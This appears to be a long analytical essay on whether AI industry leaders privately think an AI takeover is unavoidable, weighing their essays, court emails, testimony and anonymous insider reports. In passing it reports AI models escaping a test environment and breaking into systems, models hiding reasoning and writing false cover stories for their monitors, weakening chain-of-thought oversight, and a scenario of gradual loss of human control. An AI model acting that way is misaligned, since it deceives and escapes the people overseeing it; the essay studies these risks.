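By January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman was describing "lights out for all of us" as only "the bad case". Garrison Lovely noticed the same softening in his language in late 2024. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Yet that October he said yes when asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence.

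These remarks are more compatible than they seem, because the greatest threat can still be an unlikely one. A car crash may be the greatest threat to a healthy thirty-year-old, though most never have a serious one. Altman has ranked this danger first for a decade, but has sounded less sure that it will happen.

He sounded more worried in September 2026. On September 1 he wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI creators race to understand their creations*). Ten days later he told Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not (Shontell, 2026, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*). If he meant it, he thinks OpenAI's own work carries a risk below 10% over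 that period, but he could still put it at 9%, or think that his rivals' work carries more.

In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman also said he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He called OpenAI's planned share sale "ill-timed" and said it would not take place until 2027. He said the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, surprised him and led to the company's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy. But he resisted calling that and related incidents a total loss of control.

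Soon afterwards he described in a post two ways that AI could go very badly. Humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else (summarized in Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He wrote of a "narrow middle path" between the two. The path is narrow because the obvious protection against losing control, putting a few careful people in charge of all powerful AI, would bring about the second danger.

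Altman said that people must avoid losing control and described a way to do it, which he could not sincerely say if he thought it was too late. He also called losing control "unacceptable", but that alone doesn't show whether he expects it. He argued that people can stay in control on the condition that the industry puts safety ahead of speed and competition. He didn't claim that OpenAI could meet this condition alone, and in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), he urges the companies to put egos and competition aside.

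### Dario Amodei

Amodei's estimates of the risk have barely changed. He put it at 10 to 25% in October 2023 and at 25% in September 2025. Both estimates imply at least a 75% chance of avoiding the outcome, so neither comes close to a claim that it is too late.

Amodei's essays have changed more. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was about how good life could become if AI went well. Its January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was about what could go wrong, and he said in it that he found it daunting to write.

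He made his strongest statement of inevitability in the sequel, where he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. If one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to make them stop. He concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable".

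That commits him to the first of the five beliefs, but he rejected the rest of the case for despair. Some pessimists argue that training an AI on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replied that they were mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that real models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. He still thought models were unpredictable enough for some to become dangerous. But he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and said the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully.

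One could make the same complaint about his view of a slowdown. If enough powerful people write that slowing down is untenable, fewer governments will try it.

He proposed a more modest remedy, in which democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a few years' lead and use it to build AI more carefully. He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even this. His confidence at the end of the essay rests partly on the work of safety researchers and partly on courage and the human spirit, which is closer to faith than to a forecast. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing the slowness of politicians to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

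Then he changed his mind about slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gave was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, no worse in its aims but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

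Amodei also thought the pause that Musk and others had called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. In his view, studying them for dangerous behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, so researchers could now use extra time to study it. He thought that even a year or two, if they used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

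His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

The plan is less of a reversal than its title suggests, because "pacing" would not halt training, and in January he had already seen a path to "slight moderation". But he had also written then that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. The two developments that changed his mind were about AI, not China. He seems to have decided that the extra time was worth much more than he had thought.

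In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which comes closest to answering the suspicion directly. He objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He wrote that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He still thought stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop".

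That promise is hard to reconcile with a secret belief that it is too late, since he would then be breaking it every day. But by his own reasoning, keeping the promise would achieve little, because if only Anthropic stopped, someone less worried would build the dangerous system a few months later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front and setting a good example is justified only if good work can make the risk acceptable. That is a reason to discount the optimism as evidence about AI, but a much weaker reason to think Amodei is faking it, since someone who has staked his career on a belief usually holds it.

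### Jakub Pachocki

OpenAI's chief scientist has given the most detailed public account of what the developers can't yet do. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on September 6, he described two main ways of training a model to behave well and explained why neither is reliable enough.

One way to make a model behave well is to reward good behavior while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average, but the model may not apply the lesson to situations unlike those in its training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into systems they should not have entered. Another way is to build on the good behavior the model has already learned from the text it was trained on, such as by training it further on specially written examples. But if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to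 twist its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or punishing what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide anything. Pachocki wrote that this safeguard was getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

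He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Pachocki feels trapped in the race but doesn't think it is too late. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same passage, he stressed that greatly accelerating this research might not be right for everyone to do together. He said that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary, but that broader action was needed. He expects the current path to lead to machines that increasingly drive their own development, and says that "we all need to make a conscious choice" about how to proceed.

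### Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia

Demis Hassabis's view is harder to infer. In October 2023 he said that people must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and couldn't risk the same delay with AI, which implies that there was still time in 2023. In February 2025 he said it seemed "insane" to claim there was nothing to worry about, but he could have said that whether or not he thought it was too late.

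Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, said in 2011 that he didn't know how likely AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." In January 2025 he put the chance of human-level AI within three years at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5 to 25% chance of extinction by about 2029, but he made the estimates more than thirteen years apart and may no longer hold the first. Neither estimate shows whether he thinks people can still reduce the danger.

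Their boss, Sundar Pichai, was more forthcoming in June 2025, when he argued that a high risk would rally humanity against it.

At Meta, Alexandr Wang has sounded more worried than Mark Zuckerberg, who once hoped to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. In March 2025, when he still ran the data company Scale AI, Wang warned against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. He said such a project would typically lead to "extreme escalation", and that the worst foreseeable outcome was "omnicide", the death of everyone. He was arguing against a government policy, so he must have thought governments had a choice.

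Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who once compared AI to a microwave oven, now takes its abilities more seriously. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he was among those speaking in September 2026 of the arrival of *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But a person can believe that AGI has arrived without fearing it.

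Someone who thought it was too late and wanted to keep selling chips would play down the danger, but so would someone who wasn't worried. The second explanation is more likely because many of the AI researchers in Field's survey, who weren't selling chips, also thought the risks were overstated.

### Giving up control on purpose

The argument in November 2026 was about whether people *should* keep control. According to Mills, the Anthropic employees who thought that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority had reached a "consensus". Her unnamed sources didn't say how many employees agreed, and a consensus among people who already hold a view doesn't show how common that view is.

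Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and that it was important to advocate for this. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and that only some who hold it think it is good.

Mills also collected remarks in which Amodei had favored, or at least imagined, giving decisions to AI:

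- In 2024 he suggested that professors might one day take orders from AI systems that led the research.
- In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.
- In February 2026 he said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives depend, though society would need time to adapt.
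- That same month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that he had often advocated human control in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

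According to Castro's report, Amodei himself called it absurd to say that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and he also said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Most of the remarks fit that distinction, since a hospital that lets an AI choose the dose can go back to letting doctors do it. The remark about an economy run by AI does not fit well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented it as one possibility, and said that the AI systems' choices could come from human values.

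Wanting a handover is different from thinking that nobody can prevent one. A leader could hold any of the four positions below.

| | Thinks people could keep control | Thinks nobody can prevent its loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants a handover** | Would give up control by choice | Welcomes what is coming |
| **Doesn't want one** | Campaigns for human control | Has given up, as people suspect the leaders have |

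In the employees' reported view, "will" is a forecast and "should" is advice. Advice to hand over authority only makes sense if people could keep it. Mills described the alternative as "fighting to retain control", which suggests that the employees think a fight is possible, although they may expect people to lose it. So if the report is accurate, it puts some of them in the top row but doesn't show which column they belong in. Amodei's statements put him in the left-hand column, whichever row he belongs in.

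The distinction could fail in practice, because someone could favor every step toward an AI takeover and sincerely deny favoring the takeover itself. Suppose a country lets AI run its power stations, then its hospitals, then its tax system, and each decision is sensible because the AI does the job better. After twenty years, nobody remembers how to do these jobs, and switching the AI off would kill thousands of people. The country can no longer correct or stop the systems that run it, even though nobody chose that outcome.

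### Why the tone changed

New evidence, commercial interest or a change in what audiences wanted to hear could explain why the leaders sounded more alarmed in 2026.

Commercial interest isn't much help in judging which developers are sincere. Investors like reassurance, so a simple commercial motive would have led to the opposite of what happened. Amodei published his September essay two months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, while Altman said that his own company's sale could wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a subtler commercial explanation, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed limiting its speed. A speed limit suits whoever is in front. That might explain Amodei's enthusiasm, but Altman and Musk also welcomed the proposal, and they were behind. One could say that they wanted the leader to slow down, but then commercial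 interest can explain support from both the leader and its rivals.

Altman's interview and Amodei's essay came in the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, when it had suddenly become normal to talk about extinction. Pachocki's essay came out two days before the resignation, and Altman's remark that nobody fully understood the consequences came a week before it. By Timur Kuran's reasoning about how people hide unpopular opinions, these two earlier statements are better evidence of what the speakers thought.

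Amodei's public tone has also run against the prevailing mood. By his account, worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were more interested in its opportunities. He published his optimistic essay in the first period and his gloomy one in the second. Someone telling audiences what they wanted to hear would have done the reverse. Quartz observed that the gloomy essay "also reads as a positioning statement", and a reputation for candor is useful to a company that markets itself as the careful one. But that reputation was also useful in 2024, so it does not by itself explain why the later essay was gloomier.

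New evidence best explains the timing. Amodei and Altman both cited the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei and Pachocki both wrote about AI speeding up its own development. Both happened inside the companies, so the leaders could see them coming before the public did. The uproar over Coxon probably made it easier for some of them to say in September what they had begun to think in the summer.

### What a call for a slowdown assumes

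Someone who sincerely recommends a slowdown to prevent an AI takeover must think a slowdown would make a takeover less likely, so they can't consistently believe it is too late to avert one.

This makes the recent essays stronger evidence than the usual reassurances. A leader who had given up could call the risk "manageable" without lying. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is more definite, and it would be a lie if he privately thought nothing would help. The same goes for Ball's warning, which Axios quoted from a personal essay, that a loss of control is entirely possible "if we do not act".

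A leader who believed it was too late to avert a takeover could still call for a slowdown. Amodei's botnet would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and someone who expected a takeover in 2035 might still want to avoid that in 2027. A leader who expects a refusal also risks little by asking. On the day Coxon resigned, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry, so his company won't have to observe them until everyone else does. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

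A developer can sincerely call for government action without expecting it to happen. Amodei wrote in January that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization struggles to restrain it at all. A chief executive who concluded from this that no government will ever restrain it could expect a takeover and still publish essays about how to prevent one, without writing anything he thought was false.

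## Reports, testimony and documents about private views

Published essays can't show what AI leaders say in private, but some of their private statements have become public through a lawsuit, a resignation, anonymous sources and gossip. The leaders' own emails are the most direct evidence, because they don't depend on anyone else's memory or motives. A colleague's account is less direct. Stories from a friend of a friend are often the most quotable, but they are much weaker evidence than either.

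### Altman's email of May 2015

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December.

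The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on LessWrong, reproduces it. The compiler used AI to transcribe the court files and then checked every message against them. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the same wording, so the text is reliable.

Altman's email is about as good as evidence of a private belief gets, because it is a dated message to one person from someone who now runs a frontier developer. He thought someone would build advanced AI whatever anyone did, but he didn't mention losing control of it. The rest of the email is evidence that he didn't think a takeover was unavoidable, since who got there first could only matter if the outcome was still open. He also promised that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", which would make little sense if he thought regulation was useless.

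Private emails can also be written to persuade. Altman wanted Musk's backing, and he argued that nobody could stop AI, so a rival to Google should build it. He may have believed this, but the argument was also well suited to Musk, who was afraid of Google, and it gave Altman a reason to do something he wanted to do.

The email is also less alarming than the public blog post three months earlier, in which Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

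### The rest of the court record

Altman's later emails to Musk describe plans for keeping AI safe. In June 2015 he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and he planned to publish a letter on the constraints the world needed. In October he proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk replied that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. These plans suggest Altman thought an AI takeover could still be averted, though he may have proposed them to reassure Musk, who as a donor probably needed some reassurance.

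One exchange shows a gap between what OpenAI's founders said in public and what they thought. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away, which OpenAI was then promoting in interviews, might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, answered for the group, and Musk agreed ("Yup"). Sutskever argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

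That would have surprised a recruit who took the company's name literally, but the founders didn't hide the idea for long. In March, Greg Brockman got Musk's approval for an answer to Wired magazine, which said that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The exchange shows that these people would slant a message about safety when it helped them hire, but not that they were hiding despair, because Sutskever was explaining how to avoid a danger.

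Most of the fears in the emails are about other people. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, and said that Musk could become a dictator himself under the structure he wanted. A dictator with a powerful AI is a different danger from an AI that nobody can correct, so these messages are little evidence of their views on an AI takeover.

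The same letter gives a reason not to assume that private correspondence is candid. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had kept their concerns, including one about absolute power, from Musk and Altman during weeks of negotiation because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing them as partners. A chief executive could also be less than frank in an email.

The clearest private forecast about alignment in the collection is optimistic. In January 2018, after Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google, Brockman replied that the company was uniquely "on trajectory to solving safety (at least in broad strokes)" within three years. He was trying to keep Musk interested, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate. But if he thought the problem was hopeless, he was lying to Musk in private as well as to the public.

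Musk himself sent the bleakest message, on 26 December 2018. He wrote that without dramatic change OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google, "Not 1%", and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name is again redacted in the court papers. His complaint was about which person would control AI, so he had given up on OpenAI but not on human control of AI. He was also wrong about OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT less than four years later and left Google having to catch up.

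#### A diary and some testimony

A diary should be better evidence of private views than an email, since the writer usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. Musk's lawyers read parts of Brockman's diary to the jury in May 2026. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that he called the nonprofit mission "a lie" and that the judge cited the entries when she refused to dismiss the case.

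These entries are candid and unflattering, and they are about money. The lawyers picked them to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, and the judge had warned both sides not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. The diary could therefore also contain despair about humanity's future that the lawyers left out as irrelevant.

Witnesses were under the same restriction. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That implies that safe AI is possible, but he was defending himself against the accusation that he stole a charity and was unlikely to tell the jury otherwise.

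An OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's trial coverage in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk was suing the witness's employer, but if the account is true, Musk was less patient about safety in private than on podcasts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if he were hiding a fear of AI takeover.

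### People who were in the room

Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 is the most direct evidence that AI leaders are more frightened than they sound. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accuses executives and senior researchers of softening their wording for the press and writes, "I hear the same people express fear privately." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the post at length.

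Coxon's signed account is only one step removed from the executives, but it doesn't name or quote any of them. "Many executives and senior researchers" might include Dario Amodei, or it might mean a dozen people two levels below him. People can also fear an outcome while assigning it almost any probability. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement to the same effect in 2023, but without the date.

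Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said Anthropic believes it is the only responsible laboratory and is therefore racing to get there first. This explanation of why the company keeps going doesn't involve despair either, because a company that believed this would think a responsible winner could still make the future turn out well.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues confirmed the fear and stayed in their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% within a decade alarmed many people, added that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly heading for one. His "not yet" suggests he thought a plan was still possible, which is far from believing it is too late.

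Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), wrote, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

If worry at Anthropic rises with seniority, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may be the most worried person there. But Marks didn't explain how he knew about the pattern, and it could reflect who joined early. Anthropic's first recruits joined a small company that talked constantly about danger, and they have had the longest time to be promoted. Senior staff could therefore be more worried because of the views they arrived with, rather than anything they have learned since. Even if Amodei is the most worried, he needn't be hiding a more pessimistic view. His public estimate of a 25% chance of things going really badly is already higher than the threshold Hubinger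 gave, although Hubinger was estimating extinction alone.

An older private message is in some ways better evidence, because its author wrote it before such talk was fashionable. In about late 2023, Garrison Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee replied that they had discussed it at length with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This counts against the theory that the leaders invented the danger to sell AI. But the founders were professing the same concern in public at the time, so the message shows only that they meant what they said, and "usually" allows for some who didn't.

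#### What companies wouldn't let people say

In late September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes one of them, Vishal Maini, as saying that when he first joined Google DeepMind, talking to outsiders about possible human extinction "wasn't permitted by anyone at any level of the organization".

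If Maini remembered this correctly, his account is stronger than Coxon's complaint in one respect, because he described a rule and not just a habit of careful phrasing. The rule would also help explain why so little is known about what Hassabis thinks. It can't have lasted, since Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. A company might forbid the subject because its leaders were terrified, because they thought it was nonsense that would upset customers, or because Google's lawyers asked them to, so the rule would show only that someone feared the publicity.

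Palisade openly agrees that the companies are gambling with people's lives, and in October it was still looking for a sceptic willing to appear on camera. Twelve worried employees are easy to find among thousands, so the interviews are good evidence of what those twelve think, but not of how common their views are.

Herbst also looked for a difference between leaders and staff in the pronouns they use for AI, which speakers rarely plan. He took 3,707 short passages from interviews with six people and had language models label what each pronoun referred to, without knowing who was speaking or when. The four researchers among the six called AI "they" about four times in ten before the summer of 2026, and seven times in ten in September. Altman and Amodei called it "it" nineteen times in twenty in their 2026 interviews.

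Perhaps the researchers now think of AI as many agents with their own plans, while the chief executives either don't or avoid sounding as if they do. But chief executives also spend more time talking about AI as a product, and people don't usually call a product "they". Herbst points out that Palisade had asked the researchers directly about extinction, which probably explains part of the jump.

### What anonymous insiders told Axios

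Two reports in the autumn of 2026 relied on anonymous sources inside the companies. On October 9, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They had in mind something like a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

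According to Curi, this planning differs from ordinary corporate disaster planning and the war games the Pentagon has run for decades because many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI disputed that, saying that it didn't treat its scenarios as inevitable and used them to prepare for a range of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

Despite the word "inevitable" in the report, the executives were planning for the period after the first disaster, which would have made little sense if they expected AI to be in charge by then. Their scenarios still included angry voters and a Congress that could pass laws. They expected Democrats to control Congress and use it against AI. The companies thought regulation had no chance for now, and they wanted to influence the measures Washington would consider after the disaster.

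Curi's report fits what a chief executive had told Stuart Russell, that governments would act only after a disaster. It suggests that other executives share that expectation and have started to prepare for it. These executives may be cynical, but they expect governments to retain some power over AI.

On the other hand, the planners thought a shutdown would be hard because so many *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are already in circulation, and experts told Axios they doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system. A government can't recall models that thousands of people have copied. That would matter a great deal if those models were capable of taking over, but the executives were worried about people using today's models for attacks.

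*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could release their most powerful models safely. According to the report, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

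Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others doubted this and wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Even this gloomier group must think that stopping would help. One researcher told Mills that if the companies kept building models until they were smarter than people, the models would be able to trick people, and many existing safety methods would fail. This warning is conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

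#### Are the bosses more worried than their staff, or less?

Coxon heard executives express fear in private, and Marks thought that concern rose with seniority. But several of Mills's sources felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit before safety. If those sources are right, executives worry too little about the risks, rather than privately believing that it is too late to avert a takeover.

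These accounts might describe different people, since Mills covered two companies and Marks works at one. "Senior" can also mean a researcher who has been at a company for six years but has never held a leadership role. Or the same executive might fear extinction in 2030 and still underestimate how badly a particular model behaved recently, because the engineers see the test results first. Executives could also be hiding their fear from their staff as well as from the public, but Coxon heard a lot of it while on the staff.

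Anonymous sources also have their own aims. In *AI*, a newsletter essay on the Axios report, Parekh (2026) argues as a devil's advocate that while governments decline to slow the industry, worries like these may be the next best way to slow it. An employee who wants a slowdown but can't persuade their company has a good reason to talk to a reporter.

Parekh also gives a reason to listen to insiders. They use models that outsiders may not see for a year or two, and with far more computing power. In 36 hours, one research run at Anthropic produced about 31 million *tokens*, the pieces of words companies use to measure a model's output. By his estimate, the most expensive consumer subscription would allow about a tenth of that. People who have watched such a system work could reasonably be more frightened than people who have used only consumer chatbots.

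### "They'll die either way"

The most sensational evidence comes from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. In the autumn of 2025 he told the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* that the companies talk differently in private than in public. He said that the people concerned don't always tell him this directly and that "it's usually one step removed". Someone he has trusted for years, for example, will describe to him a meeting with the head of one of the biggest AI companies.

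He then recounted what a friend had told him and some others after interviewing many people at the very top of the AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on determinism, then on "the inevitable replacement of biological life with digital life", and finally on the view that this would be a good thing anyway. By this account, they found it thrilling to start a fire. "They feel they'll die either way," the friend concluded, so they would rather light it and see what happens. The host said this perfectly described what he had heard himself.

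People who really think that digital life will inevitably replace biological life believe that it is too late to avert an AI takeover, and something worse besides. This is the only item here that attributes that belief to people at the top of the companies in so many words. So it deserves a careful look, starting with how it reached the public:

1. An unknown number of unnamed people at AI companies spoke to Harris's friend.
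2. The friend, also unnamed, boiled their answers down to a few sentences.
3. Harris repeated those sentences on a podcast.
4. Software transcribed the podcast. The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert*, as the transcript is titled, spells ChatGPT as "Chachi P'tee" at one point.

The software is the smallest problem, since the host repeated the key phrase. The friend's summary is a bigger one because it combines many conversations into one account, and no single person may hold all the views in it. One person might have said that AI was inevitable, another that digital minds would be our worthy successors, and a third that life is short. Each of them could be less resigned than the combined account.

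The friend also said they retreated into determinism when grilled about their motives. People who have to justify what they are doing often say it would have happened anyway, and this is as likely to be an excuse as a forecast. One could tell which by asking whether they would support a treaty that stopped everybody, but Harris didn't report whether his friend had asked.

It isn't clear what dying either way means here. The developers might mean that they will die whether they or a rival builds superintelligence, in which case they are caught in a race but a general halt might save them. They might mean that superintelligence will kill everyone whatever anybody does, which is the only one of the three meanings that amounts to "too late". Or they might mean that everyone dies of something, so they may as well gamble on a machine that could cure old age. Harris went straight on to say that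 some of them hope to live forever if AI turns out well.

Harris wasn't a neutral source. He argued in the interview that belief in inevitability helps bring about what it predicts, and that people must step outside it. His account of AI's builders as fatalists with a religious streak directly supports that argument. The account may still be true, and it closely resembles the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball described a year later from inside OpenAI. But Ball, like Harris, was describing the industry's mood and didn't name anyone.

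#### A one in five chance of extinction

Harris also told a story about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. Someone asked the co-founder what he would do if there was a 20% chance that everyone would die and an 80% chance of utopia. He said he would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia. Harris didn't make clear whether he had heard this from the co-founder or from someone else, though he remembered hearing that the answer was matter-of-fact.

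The host replied that it was almost word for word what a successful friend had told him about a conversation with the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company in the world. The friend's account could be independent confirmation, but both accounts could equally come from the same conversation, since few founders fit either description.

The co-founder's answer is weak evidence of what he believes, because the odds came from the question. He said he would accept a 20% risk but didn't say he thought that was the actual risk, and a man who expects utopia four times out of five hasn't given up. If the story is accurate, he is reckless with other people's lives, but that doesn't show he secretly believes it is too late.

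The host had also heard from a billionaire friend that some people running AI companies privately put the chance of disaster much higher than 5% but felt caught in a race. By the time he said this, Amodei had publicly given a figure of 25% and Musk one of up to 20%, so little of this, if any, was secret.

### Page and Zuckerberg

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly doesn't mind whether humanity stays in charge. According to a New York Times account that a reader posted beneath the *OpenAI email archives*, he argued with Musk about this at a party, in front of other guests. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over the digital life of the future.

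Musk has told this story for years. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk repeated it under oath and gave it as the reason OpenAI exists. Musk dated the conversation to 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, so either there was more than one quarrel or someone misremembered the date. Musk was also suing over OpenAI's founding purpose, and the story makes that purpose sound noble. But there were other guests at the party, and Lovely found several independent sources who said that Page had dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental nonsense.

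If these accounts are accurate, Page expected a takeover, or at least thought one likely, and saw nothing wrong with it. He didn't say that nobody could prevent it. When he called Musk a specieist, he was objecting to Musk's wish to prevent a takeover, and they would have had little to argue about if Page had thought prevention impossible. Page hasn't run Google's parent company since 2019, and Hassabis may not share his view.

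Mark Zuckerberg reportedly asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings out of fear of lawmakers, not of AI. Lovely adds that Zuckerberg brought several Facebook researchers to the meeting to back him up, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who has long thought the danger overblown. Two years later, according to a message in the court files, Zuckerberg was publicly calling Musk's fears "hysterical" and saying that machines would always be subservient unless "we really mess something up". His private request is consistent with his public statements, so he seems to have been unworried, at least then.

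### How much of this points to "too late"?

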